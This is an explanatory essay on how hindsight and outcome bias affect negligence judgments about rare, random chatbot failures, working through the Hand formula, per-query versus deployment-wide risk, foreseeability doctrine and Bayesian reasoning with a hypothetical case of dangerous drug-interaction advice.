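# Hindsight Bias in Judging Random and Opaque AI Failures

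## How negligence law judges the past, and how language models fail

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable than it was because one knows that it happened. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on it. The bias matters in negligence trials because a judge or jury who knows that someone was injured must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care before anyone knew the outcome. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, raise this problem in a new form because their failures are partly random and hard to explain.

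In a hypothetical case, a company runs a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. A man on a prescription blood thinner asks whether he can add an ordinary painkiller for his back. The chatbot nearly always answers questions like his by warning that the combination can cause bleeding and advising the user to speak to a pharmacist. This time it replies that the combination is fine. He takes both drugs for a week and is hospitalized with internal bleeding. The chatbot gives a dangerous answer of this kind once in every hundred million queries, counting queries on all subjects. The man sues, and the jurors read the transcript of his conversation, which contains his question and the dangerous answer but no information about the other 99,999,999 queries.

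### What the injured man must prove

A plaintiff in negligence must prove four things, which Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) list in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* as duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty means that the company owed this user care. Breach means that it failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Causation connects the breach to the bleeding. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a standard jury instruction, the negligence must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The damage here is the hospital stay. Under California's companion instruction on breach, *401. Basic Standard of Care* (reprinted by the law firm Nakase Wade), jurors must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, which includes not knowing the future.

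A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that American courts use foreseeability to decide duty, breach and proximate cause (the limit on how remote a consequence a defendant must pay for). The result depends heavily on how broadly the harm is described. The man's lawyer will describe the risk broadly, as chatbots sometimes giving wrong medical advice, while the company's lawyer will argue that nobody could have predicted this sentence about these two drugs. Abungu expects this dispute in cases about AI agents and wants courts to resolve it mostly in the plaintiff's favour when deciding duty, but to examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause.

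Other writers divide along the same line. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce in reply to a new input. It gives weight to the answer that failures are foreseeable as a class, but finds that this does not settle how to share fault between developer and user. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which deals with lawyers who filed court papers containing AI fabrications, goes further and treats fabrication as a foreseeable engineering risk that can follow calculably from a model's design and its input. Selbst (2020), by contrast, writes in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* about doctors, financial advisers and others who rely on AI recommendations, and fears that courts will find the errors unforeseeable and that injured people will regularly go without compensation.

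The best-known way to make breach precise comes from a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak in time to call for help. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, writing for a federal appeals court, weighed three quantities: the probability of the accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). An owner who leaves out the precaution is liable if

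B < P × L.

Hand did not assign numbers to any of the three. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

In a simple example, a landlord knows that the handrail on a shared staircase is loose. Fixing it would cost $80. A fall would cost a tenant about $30,000, and the chance of a fall over the coming year is 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $30, so the Hand formula does not require the repair. If the chance is 1 in 300, the expected loss is $100, and not fixing the rail is a breach. A juror who hears about a broken hip and guesses 1 in 300, when a careful landlord would have guessed 1 in 1,000, therefore reaches the opposite verdict. The chatbot case is harder still because P can refer to one query or to a year of queries, and the two probabilities are very different.

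### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

The founding experiment on hindsight dates from 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups read an added sentence saying that one of the endings had really happened, which was untrue for three of the groups. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending. Students who weren't told an ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, and those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

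Those students had not been told to ignore the ending, and Fischhoff conceded that some of the rise could in principle be honest learning. A follow-up came closer to a juror's task by asking new students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates for the reported endings were still 9.2 points higher on average. Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of students rated this detail 5.8 if they believed the British had won and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had.

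The size of the effect is less certain than its fame suggests. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Two failed, though their abstracts share almost the same sentence and may describe a single project. One of these, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians on the version where people try to ignore the outcome. It found no significant difference, and a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations when all the comparisons were pooled. Courts would be unwise to rely on a fixed number from these studies.

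Outcome bias is the separate error of judging a decision worse because it turned out badly, even when one judges its risk to be the same. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated it by telling people the odds. Twenty undergraduates read about a physician who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, and rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Both versions stated the 8% risk, so a changed view of the risk cannot easily explain the drop. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, which appeared even among those who said that outcomes should not count.

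Hindsight bias inflates jurors' estimate of P in the Hand formula. Outcome bias doesn't change that estimate, but it leads jurors to blame the defendant even when the burden of the precaution exceeded the expected harm. The two biases would also need different remedies. A company that proves its rate of one in a hundred million gives jurors a reason to correct an inflated P, but the physician's case suggests that some would still blame the company for the injury.

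Kamin and Rachlinski studied the problem with a mock trial. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. An operator on duty through the winter could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so under the Hand formula the city should hire the operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. Others heard nearly identical testimony as a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. A third group heard the trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone.

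| What the students heard | Operator needed, or city liable |
|---|---|
| Planning hearing, no flood yet | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Trial after the flood | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| Trial after the flood, with the warning | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

Most of the students at the trial found it negligent to make a choice that three quarters of the planners had made. The warning had almost no effect. Students at the trials also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood than the planners did, which suggests hindsight bias and not only a wish to blame somebody.

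The result calls for caution because the groups were small, the students decided alone rather than as a jury, and nobody told them that the plaintiff bears the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski also noticed that, among students who reached the same verdict, probability estimates hardly differed between the hearing and the trial. Some students may have chosen a verdict first and then picked a number above or below 10% to match it. If so, the estimates are partly justifications for the verdicts, and the experiment separates hindsight bias from outcome bias less cleanly than the operation scenario with its stated 8% risk.

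### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

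pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator of the system chooses. A low T concentrates nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token. A higher T gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it.

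This is why the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose the answer to the question about the painkiller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening with the token "Yes." Most answers that open this way add a caution ("Yes, but only if your doctor agrees"), but 1 in 100 gives only reassurance. The chance of the dangerous answer to this prompt is then 1 in 100,000. If 1 in 1,000 queries is a question of this sort, and no other question produces such an answer, the rate over all queries is 1 in 100 million, as in the invented case.

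The same overall rate could also arise if one peculiar wording, which users type once in a hundred million queries, got the dangerous answer every time. The transcript would look the same. Someone would have to run the man's prompt again many times to tell whether the answer was a rare random output or a fault that the prompt reliably triggers.

A model's output distribution is the full set of responses it could give to a prompt, each with its probability. If a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from at each step, it has 10 to the power of 1,000 possible strings of 200 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish with a probability close to zero, but there are still far too many sensible ones for anybody to read before release, so a developer can only test a sample. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness for a given prompt, but the top-scoring answer may still be wrong, and users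 will word their questions in ways that no tester tried.

People also often call these systems "opaque" because even their developers have no readable reason for a given answer. A developer has the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and can in principle repeat the calculation behind any answer. But while an engineer who takes apart a failed brake may find a cracked part, a developer who inspects the weights will find no line that recommends painkillers to people on blood thinners. In large models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Abungu describes mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to translate such calculations into terms people can follow, as having succeeded mainly on small networks and simple tasks, with some progress on larger ones. Abungu also disputes that opacity is unavoidable, arguing that developers chose accuracy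 and efficiency over systems they could interpret and should answer for that choice.

### The claim in four parts

Defence lawyers already put forward a short version of the claim under examination. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, who practise at the firm BakerHostetler, warn that once a case turns on whether the harm was preventable, "jurors substitute hindsight for engineering judgement". They illustrate this with imagined trials and offer no data. The fuller claim is that four features of AI systems make a harm look more foreseeable than it was:

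1. Outputs come at random from a vast range, and after the harm jurors attend to the one that occurred.
2. Jurors see a single transcript, which carries no information about the failure rate (harmful outputs divided by all relevant outputs).
3. Investigators who already know the output construct an explanation for it, and the explanation makes the cause look obvious.
4. A tiny risk per query becomes near-certainty of some harm across a whole deployment, and jurors may confuse the two.

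Testing all of this requires both probability theory and experiments on human judgment. Probability theory can determine how the risk of one query relates to the risk of a year's traffic, and how far one bad answer should lower anyone's opinion of the developer's care, but it cannot predict what jurors will do. The experiments can show whether people who know the outcome raise their estimates, and whether an element of chance, a neat causal story or surprise makes the shift larger or smaller. The shift could well be smaller, which would count against the claim.

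Measurements of models help show what a developer could have known before release and whether an explanation found afterwards identifies the real cause. If ordinary testing would have revealed the failure, the harm was foreseeable, and jurors who say so are not biased. Court records contain the evidence that judges and juries use, including any warning flags or error rates that lawyers introduce alongside the transcript. However, a case reaches court only if harm occurred, so these records cannot show how often equally careful or careless developers harmed nobody.

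## Small probabilities multiplied by very many conversations

In the blood-thinner case, the company can truthfully tell the jury that any given query had a one in a hundred million chance of producing a dangerous answer. If the chatbot answers enough queries in a year, the man's lawyer can also truthfully reply that the company could be almost sure its chatbot would hurt somebody that year.

### From one query to a billion

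Let p be the per-query probability, the chance that one request produces the harmful output, and let N be the number of requests in a year. A single query passes without a harmful output with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for any other, the chance that all N pass safely is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The deployment-scale probability, the chance of at least one harmful output, is the remainder:

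P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is very small, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so the formula simplifies to

P(at least one) ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

The expected number of harmful outputs is Np. With p at one in a hundred million and N at one billion, the company should expect ten harmful outputs in the year. The chance of none is e^(−10), or about 0.000045, so the chance of at least one is 99.995%. The count will fall between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time.

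| Queries in the year | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 300 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

The chatbot is equally safe in every row. A start-up with a million queries would probably run it for decades without an incident, while a large company should expect at least one within a year.

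Multiplying a small probability can easily mislead if you don't state what the probability refers to. In *Against the Odds*, a philosophical essay on due care, Helmreich and Pritchard imagine a careful trucker with a 2% chance of injuring someone, and treat an injury as virtually guaranteed over ten years of daily driving. They don't say whether the 2% is per day or per year. A 2% chance per day would mean about seven injuries a year, too many for a careful driver, while a 2% chance per year would mean only an 18% chance of injuring anyone in ten years.

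Independence is also an assumption, and it can easily be false for AI failures because every copy of a model runs on the same weights. Suppose a developer believes that a new version has a 99% chance of never giving the dangerous answer and a 1% chance of containing a flaw that produces it once in a million queries. Averaged over the two possibilities, p is still one in a hundred million, and the expected number of harmful outputs in a billion queries is still ten. But the chance of any harm is now about 1%, because only a flawed version would give the dangerous answer, and it would do so about a thousand times.

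The effect is smaller when harmful outputs are less tightly clustered. If they tend to arrive ten at a time, perhaps because a popular video prompts many people to ask the same oddly worded question, the company should expect one batch a year and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. For the same expected number of harmful outputs, such clustering makes a year with none more likely and a bad year worse.

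Differences in risk between prompts do not have this effect by themselves. As long as the failures are independent, Np becomes the sum of the separate probabilities. Ten expected failures from a common question that rarely goes wrong count the same as ten from a rare wording that always does, provided that unconnected users type it. So a lawyer who argues that harm was nearly certain needs evidence on both the average failure rate and whether failures share a cause.

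### The Hand formula at both scales

If each harmful output causes one injury and each injury costs $5 million, the expected loss per query is one hundred-millionth of $5 million, or 5 cents. Over a billion queries, the expected loss is $50 million. Assuming that every harmful output causes an injury is generous to the plaintiff, since many users would ignore the advice or check it.

Suppose the company could have a second model check every answer, and the check would catch every dangerous one. At 8 cents a query, the check costs more than the 5 cents of harm it prevents, so the Hand formula does not require it. At 1 cent a query, the formula does require it. Both results stay the same over the whole year, because N multiplies both the cost of the check and the harm it prevents. The company would pay $80 million at the higher price, or $10 million at the lower one, to prevent $50 million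 of harm.

| What the jury compares | Expected loss | Check at 8 cents | Check at 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, before the answer | 5 cents | 8 cents: not required | 1 cent: required |
| A billion queries, before the year | $50 million | $80 million: not required | $10 million: required |
| The harmful conversation, afterwards | $5 million | 8 cents: seems required | 1 cent: seems required |

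The last row contains the hindsight error. A juror who has just read the transcript may think that 8 cents would have saved this man from a $5 million injury, and that only a callous company would refuse to spend it. But the company didn't know which conversation would go wrong, so it could not have spent the 8 cents on him alone. To stop one injury, it would have had to check a hundred million answers on average, at a cost of $8 million. The cheaper check would cost $1 million per injury prevented. Dividing the burden by p in this way gives jurors a figure to compare directly with the $5 million loss.

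The students in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment could not have made this mistake, because the operator's salary and the flood risk were both yearly figures. Mixed scales can also help a defendant. The company's lawyer might compare the $10 million price of the cheap check with a 5-cent risk to each user. A less obvious mistake is to use the 99.995% chance of at least one injury as P in the formula. That gives an expected loss of just under $5 million, which makes the $10 million check look wasteful, because "at least one" counts ten injuries as one. The correct figure for a whole deployment is the expected number of injuries multiplied by the cost of each. That product is still $50 million in the clustered example, where the chance of any harm was only 1%.

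Scale matters for precautions with a fixed price. If a fault causes an expected loss of five cents per query, spending $2 million to remove it by retraining the model is justified once the company answers more than 40 million queries. A small rival with a million queries faces an expected loss of only $50,000 and can reasonably skip the retraining. Jurors who demand more of the larger company here are applying the Hand formula correctly.

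The injured man's best argument may be that the company could have checked only the queries about drug combinations of this sort. In the hypothetical case, they make up one query in a thousand, and one in 100,000 of them gets the dangerous answer, so the expected loss on each is $50. An 8-cent check on those million queries would cost $80,000 and prevent the same $50 million of harm. Even if identifying them cost a tenth of a cent for every query the company receives, that would add only $1 million.

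Selbst describes a graded scheme of this kind that the law professor Nicholson Price proposed for medical AI. A recommendation for extra monitoring would require no special testing of the AI, a recommendation for a powerful drug would require some validation, and the standard of care would never permit advice known to be wrong, such as prescribing thalidomide in pregnancy. Selbst also cites a hidden drawback of such checks. Hospital software that warns of drug interactions often gives so many warnings that doctors stop paying attention, and that loss of attention belongs in B along with the computing bill.

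Hindsight can again bias judgment about which topics the company should have checked. After the injury, everyone knows that the check should have covered painkillers and blood thinners, but beforehand this was one topic among thousands. The fair test is whether a careful company would have singled out the topic in advance. It is hard to argue that such a company would have overlooked prescription drugs, but the company has a much better case when the failure is bizarre and the subject is one that nobody associates with danger.

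### Which event has to be foreseeable

When courts decide breach, they do not ask how probable the exact event was, and most state courts do not require the plaintiff's exact injury to have been foreseeable. Abungu illustrates this with an example from Cardi's *Purging Foreseeability*, in which one of two equally drunk drivers hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The drivers are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

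By the same reasoning, a company whose chatbot hurts someone may have been unlucky rather than careless. If two firms each answer a hundred million queries with the same chatbot and the same safeguards, each has a 37% chance of hurting nobody, so one may end up in court while the other has a spotless record.

Proximate cause requires a closer match between the risk and the injury. Abungu quotes a Connecticut test, whether the harm "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", but adds that most courts consider the particular injury and the particular plaintiff. A claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too unexpected. According to Zipursky (2009), the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, accepts foreseeability in breach, gives it a smaller role in duty, and proposes replacing it in proximate cause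 with the question of whether the harm fell within the scope of the risk. Internal bleeding after bad advice about a blood thinner falls within that scope, but a broken wrist from tripping over the laptop while reading the advice does not.

Selbst uses the board game Go to distinguish kinds of surprise. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that one expert took for a mistake but that turned out to be excellent. Nobody could have predicted the move, but it was still a move in Go. Flipping the board would have been a different kind of surprise. Similarly, a diagnostic tool may fail on a patient whom nobody could have identified beforehand, but the harm is still a misdiagnosis, which anyone would expect such a tool to make occasionally.

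Selbst nevertheless thinks AI creates a foreseeability problem in practice. A doctor often cannot tell at the bedside whether a recommendation is wrong. If using the tool was reasonable, no extra care at that moment would have prevented the injury. Courts must then hold the doctor liable for every error or for none, and neither result is consistent with negligence law.

This dilemma is much weaker for a developer. A developer cannot predict the individual error either, but it can lower the error rate by training, testing and adding checks, so its level of care makes a difference. Selbst was writing about people who use single-purpose tools, and expected the category of harm to become harder to foresee as AI became more general. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is that general. Selbst also saw that generality could make harm easier to foresee, since a developer who knows that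 a system might do almost anything has more reason to expect almost any harm.

Abungu argues against developers who say that a harm was unforeseeable because it came about in a new or obscure way. Abungu blames that obscurity on the developers' own design choices and would define the foreseeable risk by category. Courts would then treat it as foreseeable that an autonomous agent can cause physical injury through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. The argument concerns AI agents that act with little or no supervision and cause personal injury, but the developer of a chatbot could raise the same defence.

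Abungu would make this change only at the duty stage, where a judge can end a case before a jury hears it. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from duty entirely, while New York courts look closely at the facts of each case. Abungu considers an objection drawn from the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, that people cannot guard against harm they cannot anticipate, so liability for it cannot make them more careful. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, and that the rule might push developers towards more transparent models.

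Liability then depends mainly on breach, the question that hindsight distorts most. Abungu is content with this, because juries have long decided cases about complicated science and courts already insist on judging defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time. The drawbridge experiment gives some reason for doubt, since a judge's warning about hindsight made almost no difference to the students' verdicts.

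In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane focuses on who is supposed to foresee an event rather than on the event itself. Ordinary people predict one another by imagining what someone else is thinking, which misleads them about machines that write like humans. When Anthropic let its model Claude run an office shop, for instance, Claude stocked tungsten cubes, which a human shopkeeper would be very unlikely to do. Rane concludes that users should not be responsible for anticipating such behaviour. Developers, however, "know to expect the unexpected" and have the time, computing power and access to measure it. The paradox is that they have little incentive to look, because a company that discovers a danger can no longer call it unforeseeable.

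Rane proposes requiring developers to investigate a system's behaviour thoroughly before release and to publish the test results, which removes the reward for staying ignorant. The argument from unequal knowledge is persuasive, but it shows less about any particular failure than it seems to, because a developer who expects surprises in general still has to decide which of countless possible ones to test for and how much effort to spend on them. Rane also overstates the case by calling random variation inescapable, since engineers can make a model repeat its answer to the same prompt.

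### If harm was nearly certain, where is the bias?

This supports a serious objection to the claim that scale makes AI harms look more foreseeable than they were. Before the year began, there was a 99.995% chance that the chatbot would give somebody a dangerous answer of this kind. A juror who learns of the injury and says that something like this was bound to happen is therefore right, and could correctly have said the same before the year began.

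The room for hindsight bias depends on how one describes the event. In the middle row of the table below, one in a hundred dangerous answers is about this pair of drugs.

| Event | Chance, judged in advance |
|---|---|
| Some user gets a dangerous answer of this kind | 99.995% |
| Some user gets one about these two drugs | 9.5% |
| This man gets one, once he has typed his question | 0.001% |

A juror can overestimate the chance in the top row by at most 0.005 percentage points. In the bottom row, a juror who thinks the man's injury was bound to happen overestimates its chance by a factor of 100,000. Courts consider the general kind of harm when they decide breach, so the objection succeeds on foreseeability, at least for a large deployment whose failures are independent and whose developer knows the failure rate.

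Developers may not know the failure rate before release. If their evidence was equally consistent with rates of one in a hundred million and one in ten billion, the chance of any harm in a billion queries was 99.995% at the first rate but 9.5% at the second. Ordinary testing would almost never produce a single failure at either rate, so developers would have to estimate the rate from more common failures. The accusation that "they must have known" can therefore be a product of hindsight even at enormous scale, though it is much stronger once the chatbot has been in use for a year and complaints have arrived.

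A juror can be right that somebody would get hurt and still be badly wrong about the failure rate, which the Hand formula depends on. If the injury leads the juror to guess one failure in a million queries instead of one in a hundred million, the expected loss rises from 5 cents to $5 a query, and the 8-cent check seems well worth its cost. Some upward revision may be justified, depending on how much more likely the bad answer was from a careless developer than from a careful one (the likelihood ratio). But the near-certainty of some harm doesn't justify it, because some harm was already nearly certain at a rate of one in a hundred million.

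### Knowing that someone will get hurt

A company that accepts the arithmetic knows that it will injure about ten people, but under the *Restatement (Third)* it does not intend those injuries. Section 1 counts a consequence as intended if the actor wants it or knows that it is substantially certain to follow. Read literally, that would include the ten injuries, but a comment limits the knowledge test to cases where the actor knows that harm will come to a particular person, or to someone in a small group in one place. A railroad or a knife maker can therefore be sure that its business will injure people over the years without intending those injuries. The same is true of the company, because a chatbot's users are scattered and anonymous, though the company may still have been negligent.

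Helmreich and Pritchard doubt that the Hand formula can answer that question for organizations "statistically certain to injure" someone. They imagine two bus companies whose brakes fail only in very rare weather. Safer brakes are too expensive for the formula to require. One company keeps its buses running because it hopes for accidents, which send customers to a car service it also owns. The other refuses to listen when its own researchers find a promising free replacement. They argue that both companies satisfy the formula without taking any care.

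These examples are less damaging than they look. The first company wants the accidents, so the law of intentional injury already covers it. The second could hear out the researchers in an hour, a very small burden compared with even a modest chance of preventing deaths, so its refusal is negligent under the Hand formula.

Their example of a surgeon is harder to answer. She takes a pill that ends her fatigue and most of her slips but makes her black out for about two seconds a week. Her patients suffer less harm overall, but Helmreich and Pritchard still think she is plainly negligent if she blacks out during an operation and injures someone, because due care includes trying not to hurt the particular patient she is operating on. They cite a 1962 appeals court ruling against a ship's captain who kept his course after learning that a crewman was missing, even though there was no reasonable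 way to save the crewman.

Selbst describes a similar case, a hypothetical hospital where AI cuts misdiagnosed cancer screenings from 10% to 5%. Machines and people make different mistakes, so most of the patients the tool misdiagnoses would have been diagnosed correctly without it. These patients are a new group of victims, and they may have no one to sue.

If due care requires effort as well as a favourable balance of costs, a company that rightly rejects the 8-cent check would still have to look for cheaper checks, aim them at the riskiest topics and follow up complaints. The Hand formula would require much of this anyway, since looking usually costs little.

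Helmreich and Pritchard want courts to measure risk by how easily the harm could have happened, meaning how little would have had to be different. A court could hardly use this measure to tell a safer chatbot from a more dangerous one. By this measure, a losing lottery ticket could easily have won, because only a few balls needed to fall differently, even though the probability of winning was tiny. Likewise, a model that draws its words at random is always a few unlucky draws from a dangerous answer, whether the rate of such answers is one in a hundred million or one in a trillion.

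A finding that the risk was unreasonable would not settle who should receive compensation. For a product with too high an error rate, Selbst asks whether the defect caused a given injury or whether a sound product would have made the same error. Suppose a careful company would have injured four people and this one injured ten. With nothing else to distinguish the ten, each has a 60% chance of having been hurt by the carelessness, which is enough under the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If a careful company would have injured six, the chance is 40%, and all ten could lose even though carelessness hurt four of them. Evidence about an individual failure can distinguish one person's case from the others. If the check that the company left out catches the man's answer every time engineers run it, his claim no longer depends on the average.

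## What one harmful output proves about a developer's care

A bad outcome can be fair evidence of carelessness, because careless people cause harm more often than careful people do. Jurors who think less of a company after hearing about an injury may therefore be reasoning well. How much their opinion should change depends on how much more often carelessness leads to such an injury than care does, and on how the case came to court.

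### Why a bad outcome counts as evidence

*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, illustrates this with 200 imaginary decisions, half of them good and half bad. Three quarters of the good decisions turn out well, and three quarters of the bad ones turn out badly, so the bad outcomes come from 25 good decisions and 75 bad ones. Someone who knows nothing about a decision should think it 50% likely to be bad, and 75% likely after learning that it turned out badly.

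The general form of this calculation is Bayes's rule:

odds of carelessness after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if careless) / P(evidence if careful).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. In the example it is 75% divided by 25%, or 3, which turns even odds into odds of 3 to 1. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Courts often refuse to reason this way. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. Most of the appeals judges thought jurors should not hear about the search, because the officer could not have known its result when he fired. The dissenters replied that the result could help jurors decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's description. The essay's reasoning supports the dissenters, since an unarmed man is less likely to move as if he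 were drawing a gun.

In the same way, the blood-thinner patient's injury is evidence of facts that jurors can't observe, such as the chatbot's failure rate or what the company's testers had found, but not of how much a reasonable company should spend to reduce a known risk. *Hindsight Evidence* gives the example of a father who looks after his children's savings and bets half of them on black at roulette. His chance of losing is 52.6% wherever the ball lands, so the result doesn't help us judge whether the bet was prudent. Likewise, if both sides agree that the chatbot fails once in a hundred million queries, the injury doesn't help settle the argument over the 8-cent check. A juror who is swayed by it anyway shows outcome bias.

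If the two sides dispute the failure rate, the injury can count against the company, but only if it suggests that the company underestimated the risk and the underestimate suggests that the company was careless. The underestimate doesn't suggest carelessness if the best available testing would have produced the same estimate. The essay discusses a forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain before a dry Saturday. The dry day doesn't count against the forecaster if the weather did something that no meteorologist understands, but it counts a little if nobody knows why it stayed dry.

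Some outcomes are much stronger evidence of carelessness than others. A sponge left in a patient's abdomen is better evidence of malpractice than a heart attack after surgery, because careful surgical teams almost never leave a sponge behind, whereas heart attacks also follow good surgery. This is true even though the sponge may cause only discomfort and the heart attack may kill. The size of a loss can matter too. If a client asks for safe investments, a 2% loss is weak evidence against the adviser, a 40% loss is stronger evidence, and a 99% loss may even point to fraud.

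### When every case contains an injury

Every negligence suit requires an injury, so the injury alone cannot distinguish a strong case from a weak one. *Hindsight Evidence* calls such evidence "inevitable" but argues that jurors should still use it. For example, careless drivers make up a much larger share of those who hit another car while changing lanes than of all drivers who change lanes. A collision alone therefore gives a juror some reason to suspect that the driver was careless.

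Legal scholars disagree about how likely jurors should assume wrongdoing is before they hear the evidence. Richard Posner and Edward Cheng favour even odds, because an unbiased court should not lean towards either side. Richard Friedman, writing about criminal trials, would start from how common the wrongdoing is in the general population. The essay extends Friedman's approach to civil cases and has jurors adjust the starting figure to account for the injury.

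The starting estimate of how likely the developer was to be careless can decide a case. Suppose that one developer in 20 is careless, and that the injury is three times as likely if the developer was careless than if it was careful. The injury then raises the chance that this developer was careless from 5% to about 14%, but a juror who started from even odds would arrive at 75%, enough for the plaintiff to win a civil case. That juror may also be counting the injury twice, first by starting at 50% because people don't usually sue for nothing, and then by treating the injury that prompted the suit as a further reason to blame the company.

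The essay itself warns against relying on general proportions when somebody has already screened the cases. Patent examiners, for example, reject inventions that seem obvious, so the inventions jurors see in patent suits are not typical. Injury suits go through a rougher screening. Lawyers turn away claims that look weak, which raises the share of careless defendants at trial, but companies settle claims they expect to lose, which lowers it. Jurors cannot know which effect is larger.

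### Hedden's defence of hindsight

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, Hedden argues that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is rational. He uses the term for any case in which someone learns that an outcome happened and then becomes more confident that the earlier evidence supported it. That increase in confidence can be justified or excessive, and he gives two reasons why it is often justified.

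A harmful outcome is a clue to what the defendant knew. Jurors judging a derailment never receive all the evidence the railroad had, because a long-serving employee has seen and heard things that no briefing can convey. Evidence usually points towards the truth, so the derailment makes it more likely that the employee had seen signs of trouble. Similarly, an injury makes it somewhat more likely that a chatbot company had received complaints or worrying test results.

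Hedden's other reason applies even when jurors have all the evidence, because they may be unsure what it supports. He imagines someone who analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one of the formulas. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of getting the cancer, and the other gives a 0.1% chance. The analyst should lean towards 99.9% after learning that an exposed person got the cancer.

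This kind of learning could account for part of the gap in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment. Suppose a student hears the testimony and thinks a yearly flood risk of 5% and one of 15% are equally plausible. Her average estimate is 10%, the threshold at which the Hand formula requires the bridge operator. A flood is three times as likely at 15% as at 5%, so after a flood she should find 15% three times as plausible as 5%, which raises her average to 12.5%. She now has a sound reason to find the city negligent. The experiment cannot show how many students were this close to the threshold.

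Hedden considers the objection that a perfect reasoner would already know exactly what the evidence supported and so would learn nothing from the outcome. He replies that even a perfect reasoner could not be certain she had made no mistake. She might hear, for instance, that her coffee contained a drug that causes subtle errors of logic in 99% of people. He adds that even if the objection succeeds, imperfect people should still use the outcome to correct their mistakes. This second reply is enough for a court, since no jury reasons perfectly.

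Hedden calls his defence partial because people may shift their opinion further than the outcome warrants, or for bad reasons, such as a need for closure or a wish to protect their self-esteem. His arguments establish the direction of the shift but not its size, and verdicts depend on the size. *Hindsight Evidence* reports that when mock jurors judged a railroad before any accident, 33% opposed running the trains, and when they judged it after one, 67% called the railroad reckless. When they judged a therapist whose patient might become violent, 9% found negligence without knowing what the patient did, and 24% did so after learning of an attack. Neither experiment shows how much of the shift was justified.

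Rare failures also challenge Hedden's premise that evidence usually points towards the truth. If the chatbot company had good evidence that each query had a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of causing harm, that evidence pointed away from harm in all ten conversations that went wrong, and only those ten can come to court. The injury may still make it more likely that the company had warning signs, but most companies in its position may have had none.

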